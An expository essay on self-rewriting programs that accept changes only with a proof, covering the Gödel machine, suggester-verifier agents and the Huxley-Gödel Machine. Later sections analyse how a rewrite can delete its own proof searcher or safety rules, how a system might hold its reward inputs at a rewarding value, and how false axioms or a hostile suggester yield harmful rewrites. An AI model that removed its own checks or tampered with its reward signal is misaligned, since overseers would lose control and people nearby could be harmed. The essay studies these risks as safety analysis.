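# Accepting a self-rewrite only if it is proved no worse than the status quo

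## What it means to compare a rewrite with the status quo

A self-modifying program can replace some or all of its own code while it runs. It may improve itself this way, but it may also damage itself, because it can overwrite the code that would catch a mistake. Some designs address this danger by allowing a rewrite only after the program finds a formal proof that the result will do at least as well as some baseline, such as leaving the code alone. The best known of these is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) presented in *Gödel Machines* as a problem solver that may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares studied a closely related design that compares proposals with a default action.

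The incumbent is the version now running. The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed rewrite. The target theorem is the statement that must be proved before the gate accepts a rewrite, and it is always an inequality between the rewrite and a baseline. Much of what the rule guarantees depends on the choice of baseline.

### Four baselines

"The status quo" is ambiguous. It can mean that the program keeps running its current code, including that code's ongoing search for better code. Schmidhuber uses this baseline, which is usually the hardest to beat because a rewrite has to outdo everything the current code would later discover without it.

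The status quo can also mean the last accepted version, treated as a finished program with a score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a function J to score every program, and compares a candidate q with the current program p by comparing J(q) with J(p). The standard then rises with each accepted improvement. A designer who wants a fixed standard can instead compare every candidate with the original version.

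The remaining option is a fixed default action, which may be to do nothing. Fallenstein and Soares write it into a fallback policy, a rule that gives a default action for each observation the agent might make. Their modest case for "do nothing" is that it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. Doing nothing is different from leaving the code alone, because an unchanged program keeps acting.

A made-up example shows how much these baselines differ. A program has ten days left to run. Its original version earned 1 point a day, and the incumbent earns 3. The incumbent is also searching for better code, and after two days it would find a version that earns 6 a day. Three candidates appear today that would earn 40, 20 and 5 points over the ten days, and none would search any further. Suppose the gate can prove every true comparison here.

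| Baseline | Ten-day total | Candidate worth 40 | Candidate worth 20 | Candidate worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the current code, search included | 54 | reject | reject | reject |
| Run the last accepted version as it stands | 30 | accept | reject | reject |
| Run the original version as it stands | 10 | accept | accept | reject |
| Do nothing | 0 | accept | accept | accept |

In the first row, the gate is right to reject a program that outperforms today's, because taking the 40 means giving up the 54. In the last row, the gate follows its rule exactly and still replaces an incumbent worth at least 30 with a program worth 5.

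### Better, or only no worse

A strict criterion requires the rewrite to be better than the baseline (>), while a weak one requires only that it be no worse (≥). Schmidhuber gives both. His main target theorem is strict, and a relaxed alternative lets the machine change itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. Fallenstein and Soares use the weak form, and Moser and colleagues define improvement strictly.

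Under the weak criterion, two equally good programs can replace each other forever without any improvement. The strict criterion prevents this, but it also blocks harmless changes, such as tidying code without affecting the score. If the scale is coarse, it can block all further changes. The simplest score that Moser and colleagues consider is 1 for a program that halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 for every other program. On that scale, a program can make only one strict improvement, from 0 to 1, after which no rewrite qualifies.

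### What the two sides of the inequality measure

The comparison is usually between expected utilities. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), where A is an act, o runs over the outcomes and U(o) is the value of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella in hand is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice.

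For self-modifying programs, as in this calculation, "no worse" means no worse on average. The walker without an umbrella does better on a dry day, and a rewrite with a valid proof can still turn out badly. A designer who finds that too risky can choose a utility function that favours worst-case performance, which Schmidhuber's framework also allows. In both cases, the verdict also depends on the exact values of the outcomes, not only on their ranking. If the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8, their ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher average, 4.4 against 4.

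The comparison also depends on how much of the future is counted. One could compare the two programs on the next task only, but Schmidhuber defines utility as the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life: u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)], where r(t) is the reward at time t and T is the last moment. He imagines a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that spends 10 of them building faster hardware. If the early years bring in less reward than carrying on as before, the plan fails a comparison over the next year but may pass one over the machine's whole life. Counting the whole life makes the proof harder, because it has to cover everything that follows from the rewrite, including all the later rewrites that the new code might make.

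A proof can show which side of the inequality is larger without computing either side. In Schmidhuber's example, a change doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof search. Installing it takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime, so it may be easy to prove the change worthwhile without calculating its exact utility.

### Why the measure never falls

The basic guarantee is a short induction. Let p₀ be the original program, pₙ the incumbent after n proposals, and J one fixed measure. When the next proposal q arrives, there are two cases:

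- The gate accepts q. Then J(q) ≥ J(pₙ), and q becomes the new incumbent, so J(pₙ₊₁) ≥ J(pₙ).
- The gate rejects q. Then the incumbent stays, so J(pₙ₊₁) = J(pₙ).

The measure J does not fall whether a proposal is accepted or rejected, so J(pₙ) ≥ J(p₀) for every n. This holds even if the source of the proposals is incompetent or malicious.

This version of the guarantee takes the last accepted program as the baseline. If the baseline is instead the original program, the same two cases prove only that no accepted program scores below p₀, and a later one can still score well below an earlier one. Schmidhuber's measure counts only future rewards, so it shrinks as the lifetime runs out, whatever the program does. For such a measure, the guarantee applies to each decision when it arises, and means that a switch is worth at least as much as not switching, given the program's axioms about the world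 at that point.

The induction rests on three assumptions, and each can fail while the other two hold.

The comparisons have to be true. If the gate accepts q although J(q) is lower, the first case no longer holds. A proof rules this out only if its axioms are true and the checker works, and Schmidhuber points out that all physical hardware is prone to error. Even occasional mistakes matter over a long run. If a gate accepts one bad proposal in a hundred, with independent errors, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of a hundred bad proposals. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires the false acceptance rates across the whole sequence of decisions to add up to a finite total.

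The measure has to stay fixed, and it has to be the right one. If a test suite changes daily, program A may beat B on Monday and B may beat A on Tuesday, so the gate would approve replacing B with A and then A with B. Schmidhuber's machine may change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. A fixed measure can still mislead. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score that the gate can compute and lowers the true score. The induction holds for the computed score in that chain, but it doesn't apply to the true score.

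The proof is about a particular program q, so the guarantee applies only if q is the program that is installed and run. It no longer holds if q is copied incorrectly or if the formal description of the machine that runs it is wrong. The second case of the induction, in which a proposal is rejected, also requires that examining the proposal leave the incumbent unchanged. If a candidate can alter files while the gate tests it, it can change the incumbent without the gate's approval.

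### Formal proofs

Here, "proof" means a proof in a formal theory, which consists of axioms (its starting statements) and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. Such a proof is a finite list of statements in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and the last line is the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a given list is a proof by checking each line in turn.

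Finding a proof can take far longer than checking one. A search that tries all proofs in order of size takes time exponential in the length of the proof it is looking for. If each step offers ten possible moves, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of fifty steps, while checking one sequence means checking only fifty lines. The search may also never end. For any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it is a theorem, so there is no general way to tell whether a search that has found nothing so far will eventually succeed.

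This asymmetry makes the rule attractive. The search can be as clever, opaque or unreliable as one likes, since a small checker inspects whatever it produces. The asymmetry also makes a rejection weak evidence against a rewrite. The rule may reject an excellent program because nobody has found a proof for it, or because the theory contains none.

### Consistent theories that prove falsehoods

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. An inconsistent theory is useless to a gate, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, including the target theorem for any rewrite. But consistency is not enough for the induction, which requires the comparisons to be true. The theory must therefore be sound, at least for the target theorems on which the gate acts.

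An exercise in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* leads to the standard example of the gap. The example adds the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to Peano Arithmetic (PA), the usual formal theory of the whole numbers. If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, but the enlarged theory still contains no contradiction. If it did, PA could refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem (below) rules out.

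A gate that used this enlarged theory could accept a harmful rewrite. For example, a rewrite might stop all useful work, search the proofs of PA for a contradiction, and collect an enormous reward if it finds one. The enlarged theory proves that the search will succeed. If the reward keeps its value however late it arrives, the theory also proves that the rewrite is better than the current program. The gate would then accept the rewrite on the basis of a valid proof, and the program would search forever without finding a contradiction.

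### Two limits on what a theory can prove about itself

Two theorems of mathematical logic severely limit the obvious remedy, which is to have the program prove that its own theory is trustworthy. Both concern formal theories that contain enough arithmetic to express and prove facts about their own proofs. For such a theory T, T ⊢ A means "T proves A", □A is the arithmetical sentence that expresses "A is provable in T", and ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1.

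By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no such theory T can prove its own consistency (T ⊬ ¬□⊥) unless it is inconsistent and so proves everything.

By Löb's theorem, if a theory T proves □A → A ("if A is provable in T, then A is true"), then T also proves A. One would like T to prove □A → A for every statement A, but it can do so only for the statements it already proves. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows by taking ⊥ for A. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent, a theory that proves its own consistency must also prove ⊥.

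A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent, and people may have good grounds for trusting T, so neither theorem makes consistency or soundness unknowable. The theorems limit what a program can prove about itself within its own theory. Let A be the target theorem for some future rewrite. Suppose the program tries to prove in advance that if its checker ever accepts a proof of A, then A is true. It can prove this within its own theory only if it can already prove A.

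## The Gödel machine's switching rule

The Gödel machine's target theorem compares what would happen if the machine switched to one candidate rewrite at a given moment with what would happen if it kept running its current code. The machine does not try to prove in general that its own theory is trustworthy. Most of the design is meant to make the comparison precise enough for a program to prove.

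### Solver, searcher and axioms

The machine runs for T time steps. Its entire memory at step t is a string of bits, s(t), and one part of that string, p, holds the software. At the start, p contains a solver and a proof searcher. The solver reads inputs from the outside world and produces outputs. It can be any existing learning algorithm, even a mediocre one. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of p.

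The solver and the searcher run side by side, and a scheduler divides the time between them. Bas Steunebrink, who worked on building a Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's group, counted the scheduler as a third component in his interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The searcher can propose changes to the solver, the scheduler and itself. One of the simplest changes Schmidhuber mentions is a new division of time between proof search and everything else.

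The searcher reasons from axioms, which are also part of p:

- Hardware axioms describe how each step changes the memory. One example is that the instruction pointer goes up by one unless a certain bit calls for a jump.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each computation and the value of certain inputs. In one example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits, which only outside inputs can change, read 11.
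- Environment axioms limit how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. They can be as weak as "the world follows some computable probability distribution" or strong enough to predict everything.
- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings.
- Initial-state axioms describe the memory at step 1, including the original software.
- Utility axioms define the utility function u.

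Software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can include instructions for printing its own text.

The machine can also turn observations into theorems. The instruction state2theorem reads part of the memory and adds a line to the proof, such as "at step 7,775,555, bits 6 to 9 were 1001". This lets the searcher use information from the inputs and find out what a program does by running it. The instruction first checks whether any of the bits it is about to read would change during the reading, as the bits used by the reading routine itself would, and does nothing if so.

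The searcher runs short proof-writing programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, rather than listing all proofs in order of length. It gives each technique time in proportion to a preset probability. A technique can extend a proof only with an axiom, a recorded observation or a valid consequence of earlier lines, so the machine does not need to verify the finished proof separately.

### From a proof to a switch

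A proof technique can write a candidate rewrite into a variable called switchprog. The candidate is a program that, when run, may change one line of p or overwrite all of it, including the proof searcher. A bit called switchbit starts at 0 and becomes 1 when a switch is due.

The gate is an instruction, check(), which works as follows:

1. It tests whether the last line of the current proof has the form of a target theorem for some time t₁.
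2. It tests whether enough time remains to set switchbit before t₁. If not, it exits and the search goes on.
3. It sets switchbit to 1. Nothing else in the machine can do this.
4. It waits until the clock has passed t₁ and then hands control to switchprog. Nothing else can start switchprog either.

The strict target theorem, which is formula (2) in Schmidhuber's paper, is:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

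Env(t₁) is the state of the environment at t₁. The symbol ⊕ means that the memory is as it will be at t₁, except that switchbit has the value shown. The left side is therefore the expected reward, from t₁ to the end of the machine's life, if switchprog takes over. The right side is the expected reward if the machine instead keeps running p, which goes on searching for other candidates.

The formula refers to the rewrite only through s(t₁), which includes switchprog, so the proof has to use switchprog's contents. The formula specifies t₁ because proving and switching take time, and a switch that would have helped when the search began may no longer help when the proof is complete. The theorem therefore applies to a specific time, and a proof that comes too late for it has no effect.

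The relaxed target theorem, formula (3), has ≥ in place of > and is otherwise the same.

### What the Global Optimality Theorem proves

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses the concern that a machine that takes the first improvement it can prove might get stuck with a mediocre one. It assumes that the axioms are consistent and can express the utility function. If the machine then runs a switchprog because of a proved target theorem, starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later. With the relaxed target theorem, the utility is at least as high.

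The proof compares the machine's only two options at t₁, which are to run the current switchprog or to keep searching. The second option includes every rewrite that the searcher would produce later, along with the time needed to find each one. If waiting for one of these rewrites were better, the right side of the inequality would be at least as large as the left, so the searcher could not have proved the strict inequality, provided that the axioms are consistent.

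The machine doesn't have to compare the candidate with each alternative separately, because the baseline already includes the alternatives, weighted by when they would arrive and how likely they are. This is an advantage over a gate that compares only current scores.

"Globally optimal" is still a strong name for the result, because the theorem does not show that the new program is the best of all programs, or even the best that the axioms could prove good. An excellent program adds nothing to the right side if the searcher would never try it, and almost nothing if the searcher would reach it only a step before the end of the machine's life. Two Gödel machines with the same axioms but different search orders can therefore make different switches, and both count as optimal under the theorem.

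Schmidhuber also considers whether a later self-change could be destructive. He replies that the first proof has to take later changes into account, because they affect the rewards that u adds up. He describes this as collapsing all the levels of "improving the way one improves" into one. The reply is correct about expected totals, but the later changes do not have to pass through check(). Switchprog may install code with a different acceptance test or none, and the original proof is then the only guarantee for whatever follows. If the new code keeps a proof searcher, the machine also cannot assume that whatever the searcher proves will be true, because Löb's theorem rules out a general proof of that within the same theory.

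### A worked comparison

Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and its current code earns 1 a step. After step 100, its searcher will find and install code that earns 3 a step. The searcher now has a candidate rewrite, A, which earns 2 a step. A comes in two versions, one that deletes the searcher and one that keeps it. Switching takes no time, and the searcher works equally well alongside the old code or A.

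| Option | Steps 1 to 100 | Steps 101 to 1,000 | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current code and its searcher | 1 a step | 3 a step | 2,800 | baseline |
| A without the searcher | 2 a step | 2 a step | 2,000 | refuse |
| A with the searcher | 2 a step | 3 a step | 2,900 | accept |

The old behaviour would earn 1,000 if it ran to the end with no further search. A without the searcher would earn 2,000, but the machine still rejects it, because accepting it would mean giving up 2,800. An observer who watched only the current output would think this a mistake.

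A with the searcher passes, though it is not the best possible program. Code that earned 3 a step from the beginning would be worth 3,000, but the searcher needs 100 steps to find it. The machine can't choose code it hasn't found, so the comparison is between 2,900 and 2,800.

These results also assume that the machine can find the necessary proofs. If its searcher cannot prove that switching yields more than keeping the current code (2,900 against 2,800), the machine does not switch and forgoes the extra 100.

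### Consistency is not enough

The last step of the optimality proof concludes that the inequality is true because the axioms prove it. This step requires the axioms to be sound, at least for target theorems, and not merely consistent.

A false axiom about the environment can lead the machine to accept a harmful rewrite. Suppose a machine controls a pump on a well that holds 600 litres, and its utility is the number of litres it pumps in 1,000 steps. The current code pumps 2 litres a step, and a rewrite would pump 5. According to the axioms, the well refills by up to 10 litres a step, but it actually refills by only 2. The machine proves from the axioms that the rewrite will deliver 5,000 litres, against 2,000 for the current code if the searcher would find nothing else, so it switches. The well then loses 3 litres a step and runs dry after 200 steps, and the dry pump burns out. The rewrite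 delivers 1,000 litres, half of what the old code would have pumped.

These axioms are consistent. They also fit the machine's experience before the switch, because a full well stays full at either refill rate when the machine takes 2 litres a step.

Consistency does suffice when every axiom about the hardware and the world is true, the remaining life is finite and known, and both totals come from a finite calculation that the theory can carry out. The theory then proves the correct ordering, and if it is consistent, it cannot also prove the wrong one. The earlier example of a rewrite that searches arithmetic for a contradiction, and whose expected reward is enormous, depends on an unlimited future. With a known deadline, the theory could calculate that the search will find no contradiction. But the truth of the axioms about the world must still be assumed, because consistency does not guarantee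 it.

Observation can also make the axioms inconsistent. After the pump's first step at the higher rate, a sensor shows 597 litres where the axioms predict 600. If state2theorem records the reading, the theory contains a contradiction and can therefore prove any target theorem. A searcher that survived the rewrite could then approve any candidate. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems, since an event with a predicted probability below 1 can fail to occur without contradicting them. Their predictions can still be badly wrong.

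### Why the machine may never switch

Some improvements have no proof, and Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power has to ignore them. No automatic gate can accept all improvements to arbitrary programs and nothing else. Schmidhuber also accepts that one can construct environments and utility functions for which no target theorem is ever provable. In these cases, the machine runs its original solver for life. It also spends computation on a proof search that never succeeds, so it can do worse than the solver would have done alone. The target theorem does not protect against this, because its baseline includes the searcher and the computation it uses.

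Other improvements have proofs that the machine will not find in time. Schmidhuber shows that his initial searcher is optimal up to a constant factor. If some technique w could produce the proof in f steps, the search takes at most on the order of f/P(w) steps, where P(w) is the preset probability of w. The factor 1/P(w) can be enormous. If each instruction in a technique is drawn from a list of ten, all equally likely, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The search could then take up to about 10²⁰ times as many steps as the technique itself. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would complete only about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps in 100 years.

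The hope is that the machine will find a faster searcher early on, but it has to use the slow searcher to find that rewrite. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them.

The baseline creates a difficulty of its own. To approve a rewrite that drops the searcher, the machine needs an upper limit on what the searcher would have achieved. In the worked example, let the searcher find the better code after step k instead of step 100:

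- Keeping the current code is worth k + 3(1,000 − k) = 3,000 − 2k.
- A without the searcher is worth 2,000.
- A with the searcher is worth 2k + 3(1,000 − k) = 3,000 − k.

A without the searcher has the higher total only if k is more than 500, so the machine would have to prove that its search will not succeed in the next 500 steps. It could find out by running the search, but that would use up half its life. If k is exactly 500, the totals are equal, and the relaxed theorem, unlike the strict one, lets the machine give up its searcher for no gain.

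A with the searcher is k points better than the current code, whatever the value of k. The proof has to show that A scores more points until the searcher finds something, and that the find comes just as soon and is worth just as much as it would be under the current code. It doesn't have to establish what the searcher will find or when, because these unknowns appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel.

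The rewards can also set an upper limit. If no step can give a reward above 3, it is easy to prove that nothing can beat a rewrite that gets 3 at every step from now on. Schmidhuber gives a similar case, in which the initial solver is a general-purpose learning algorithm with a very long set-up phase that yields no reward, while pressing a lever yields the maximum reward every time. A short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever.

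### Schmidhuber's replies

One objection to the scheme is based on Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. Taken strictly, this might leave only trivial improvements provable. Schmidhuber answers that the theorem concerns functions with infinite domains, while a typical Gödel machine encounters a limited number of events in a limited life. This is a fair answer to the claim of impossibility, because for a finite life one could in principle calculate the futures with and without the rewrite and compare them. However, the calculation may take far longer than the machine's life.

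His point that the machine need not compute either total helps a lot when a rewrite keeps the searcher and speeds something up, because most of the future is the same on both sides of the comparison. It helps less when a rewrite removes the searcher, because the future of the search is then on only one side, and the machine still has to put a limit on it.

Schmidhuber also gives a supermarket example, in which it is 8 pm, the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent will go hungry unless it leaves now, so it has no time to work out the best route in detail. It can adopt a very limited rewrite, "go to the shop", and leave the route details and tomorrow's plans for later. Schmidhuber uses the relaxed theorem here and concludes that limited rewrites are often easier to justify than total ones. That seems right, for the reason the worked example suggests. But he only asserts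 that such everyday consequences should be easy to prove. The proof would need environment axioms covering shops, streets and hunger, and nobody has written them down.

Schmidhuber answers the general complaint about unprovable improvements by saying that humans cannot do much without a proof either. This is the least convincing of his answers. People adopt many changes they can't prove useful, because tests or experience favour them. Schmidhuber's own earlier success-story algorithm did the same. It kept self-modifications that were followed by faster reward intake and undid the rest. Such a method can pick up improvements that the Gödel machine would ignore, but it can also keep changes that only looked good.

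### What the rule permits

A rewrite that satisfies the switching rule can change any part of the software. In what Schmidhuber calls uninteresting environments, where the best plan is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This is the right decision as measured by u. But if the axioms are wrong and the action stops yielding reward, the machine has nothing left that could search for another plan.

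The same applies to any safety rule that a designer writes into p. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a program with full power over its own code can rewrite all of it, including such a rule and the evaluator meant to protect it. They conclude that unconditional protection needs an enforcement mechanism outside the program's reach. They make the same point about the text of the Gödel machine's axioms, which is stored in rewritable memory and protected only by the target theorem.

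The machine can even replace its utility function, if the change is worthwhile as measured by the old one. This rules out rewrites that install a bogus function giving huge rewards for nothing, because they have no value under the old function.

The protection also covers mistakes in the original utility function. Suppose the pumping machine's axioms are all true, but its utility function counts only litres delivered, and pumping faster would drain a neighbouring village's wells. The machine correctly proves that faster pumping delivers more litres, so it pumps faster and the village loses its water. It would not install a corrected function that counted the village's water unless doing so also raised the number of litres by the old count.

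Reward signals can have a similar problem. Under the reward axiom quoted above, the total reward goes up whenever two input bits read 11, which the designer presumably means to report some useful achievement. If the machine's outputs can affect the device that sets those bits, a rewrite that holds them at 11 may be provably better than any amount of useful work.

Better proof checking would not prevent harm that comes from a false environment axiom or a badly chosen utility function. A false axiom can let the machine prove a target theorem that is false, so it makes the rewrite and does worse by its own measure. If the utility function is badly chosen, the theorem can be true and the machine can gain while others lose.

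### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) addressed implementation in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*. Two years later, Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was still working on constructing an actual Gödel machine. So far he had built a platform for it called Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own source, variables and record of unfinished function calls.

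Sleight handles the problem of reading a state that changes while it is being read. It divides the machine's operation into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gave about 50 million chances to interrupt per second on a desktop computer of the time. By default, a process stops while another inspects it. A process can cripple itself but cannot crash the underlying system. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

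He also rejected a popular design for self-inspecting languages, in which every interpreter runs inside another, without end. Such a tower would leave the meaning of the whole system without a foundation. Sleight instead uses a single interpreter and a stack of saved states. The choice matters for a Gödel machine because its hardware axioms need a finite description of how the system works.

The proofs were missing, and Steunebrink was still encoding the system's rules inside a program it could run. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that contains the prover itself and has limited resources. This work is not known to have produced a complete Gödel machine.

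### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

More recent systems use the name without requiring proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for improving coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. Schmidhuber is a co-author. Each agent edits a copy of its own code to produce a child, so the agents form a family tree. The main quantity is an agent's clade-metaproductivity, roughly the expected score of the best agent in its line of descent (its clade) when the budget runs out.

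The paper proves that access to the true values of clade-metaproductivity is enough to implement a Gödel machine. The proof covers a series of choices between a parent and its child, with a fixed number of modifications left. In that setting, clade-metaproductivity equals the expected final score after each choice, so the best policy is to choose the one with the higher value. If the values are equal, the machine keeps the parent, as under the strict target theorem.

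The assumptions remove most of the original problem's difficulty. Only the final agent's score counts, every test is repeatable, each modification uses one unit of the budget, and proofs use none. Schmidhuber's machine, by contrast, has a single life, and every step of its search uses up part of it. Most importantly, it needs a proof before it can rewrite itself. Wang and colleagues define the Gödel machine in their setting as an optimal policy, so it accepts every true improvement, including those that the 2003 design would reject because it could not prove them.

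The implemented system has no access to an agent's true clade-metaproductivity, so it estimates it as the share of benchmark tests that the agent and its descendants have passed so far. It uses this estimate to pick which agent to modify next. A child that does worse than its parent stays in the tree. The method therefore directs a search, and the Global Optimality Theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

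Wang and colleagues tested how well different estimates predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The agent's own score had correlations of 0.29 and 0.44 with that best score in the trees grown by two earlier systems, while the clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 in the new system's tree. These correlations are weighted towards agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the gap is smaller, with 0.51 for the clade estimate against 0.41 and 0.44 for the agent's own score. Still, a program's present score seems to be a poor guide to what it will lead to, which is the reason for comparing whole futures.

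The evidence that the method yields better agents is weaker. It started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks and produced one that solved 34, while the two earlier systems reached 32 and 30. A larger run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent.

### A claimed equivalence for language models

Zhang and colleagues propose a closer link to the original design. They start with a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that use their own text, guarantees that such programs exist. Zhang and colleagues claim that these programs are equivalent to Gödel machines and have the same optimality guarantee.

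The self-simulating program is equivalent to a Gödel machine only if its evaluator is replaced by a checker that accepts a change when it finds a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and its modifier is replaced by his proof searcher. The program also needs his axioms and utility function. With these changes it is a Gödel machine in a different architecture, so the two make the same rewrites. The general self-simulating program, with an arbitrary evaluator, has no guarantee.

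The transfer has problems even for the modified programs. Like Schmidhuber, Zhang and colleagues assume a consistent axiom system and infer that a proved comparison is true, so the pump example counts against their theorem as well. Their definition of equivalence also leaves out running time, although it matches the sequence of rewrites, the resulting code and the behaviour in between. Simulating a machine normally takes more steps than running it. Those extra steps reduce utility under Schmidhuber's utility function, and his target theorem includes a deadline. A slower copy could therefore miss the deadline, or a switch might no longer be worthwhile for it.

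The paper does not claim that any language model qualifies. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have the complete access to their own workings that the construction requires, and they describe existing self-improving systems as replacing proof with statistical estimates. A language model that revises its prompts or the code around it, and keeps whatever does well on a test, has no axioms about its hardware and no target theorem, so the equivalence does not apply to it.

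## An agent that falls back on doing nothing

The Gödel machine's baseline includes everything its searcher might still discover, so it is hard to put a value on. Fallenstein and Soares use a simpler baseline. Their agent has a default action for every situation and departs from it only when it has a proof that another action is at least as good.

### The suggester and the verifier

The model covers a single decision. The agent makes one observation o from a finite set and then takes one action a from another finite set. A policy is a function from observations to actions. An action determines both what the agent does to the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and what state the agent is in afterwards. Rewriting the agent's code and leaving it alone are therefore both ordinary actions.

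EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. This function contains nearly everything the agent knows about the world. The agent only needs a definition of the function in the language of set theory, so that proofs can refer to it, and never has to compute it.

The agent works as follows:

1. A suggester, which is a program that tries to improve on the default, receives o. It returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof.
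2. A verifier checks whether the proof is valid in a fixed theory T, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), and whether it proves the target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)). Here fb is the fallback policy and fb(o) is its default action.
3. If the proof passes, the agent takes a. Otherwise it takes fb(o).

The designer has reason to hope that the suggester will find something good, but does not need to trust it. Whatever it returns, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy would have done after the same observation. There are two cases:

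- The agent takes fb(o). Then the two sides of the inequality are equal.
- The agent takes a. Then T proves EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)), and if T is sound, the inequality is true.

Only the second case requires the theory to be sound, and only for sentences of this form. The designer assumes this soundness from outside T, but the agent cannot in general prove it within T. This becomes a problem when the action creates another agent of the same kind.

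The argument also assumes that the suggester returns something. If it runs forever, the agent takes neither a nor fb(o), and neither case applies. Fallenstein and Soares exclude this by defining the suggester as an algorithm that always returns an answer. A designer using an untrusted suggester would want a time limit. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring describe such a rule from Russell's earlier work on agents with limited computing time, in which the agent takes a default action if its program has no action ready at the end of a step. But a default action taken late may be worth less than the same action taken at once, and the one-step guarantee does not account for that difference. The Gödel machine's target theorem, by contrast, includes the time of the switch.

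Orseau and Ring mention that other agents could send a Gödel machine new source code with a proof that it leads to a better expected value, and the machine could adopt the code after checking the proof. A suggester-verifier agent could do the same, since its guarantee does not depend on who wrote the proposal. But the guarantee is only a minimum, so if five actions have valid proofs, a hostile suggester can always offer the worst one.

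### Why start from "do nothing"

In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) proposed an architecture that could be wrapped around various AI systems and was meant to preserve their goals while they improved radically. He wanted these systems to be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive". Fallenstein and Soares, who phrase the second aim as "almost certainly not destructive", assign the two aims to different parts of their agent.

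The fallback policy is "do nothing" because its purpose is to avoid destruction. Perhaps nobody can write a fallback policy that solves the world's most pressing problems, so the agent relies on the suggester to find something better as it runs.

The proof supports only the second aim. An agent whose suggester returns an error every time follows the design perfectly but never does any good. The default action has to be more trustworthy than the suggester, because the agent carries it out without any proof. Doing nothing is an attractive default partly because there is little in it to get wrong.

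### A fallback that keeps searching

Fallenstein and Soares describe the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent with an unusual fallback policy. By default, it rewrites itself into another suggester-verifier agent with the same kind of default. Leaving the code alone counts as rewriting it into an identical agent.

"Do nothing" can therefore mean never doing anything, or doing nothing now and considering new proposals at the next step. The two can have very different values. Suppose that never doing anything is worth 0.01, and the suggester offers an action worth 0.02. That action would use up supplies needed for a plan worth 0.9, which the suggester would find tomorrow.

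If the fallback is to do nothing forever, the action passes, because 0.02 is more than 0.01. The agent doubles its baseline but gives up the better plan, which is worth 0.9. If the fallback is to wait and search again, the baseline is worth 0.9 and the action fails. It fails even if the suggester has only a one in ten chance of finding the better plan, since waiting is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099. The action passes only if that chance is about 1.1 per cent or lower.

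The searching fallback gives the better result here but makes the proof much harder, as Fallenstein and Soares explain for the strict criterion. The fallback agent will keep accepting proofs in T, and T cannot prove its own consistency. If T were inconsistent, the fallback agent's suggester might happen to produce a valid proof for any policy, including the best possible one. The current agent cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any action is strictly better than its fallback.

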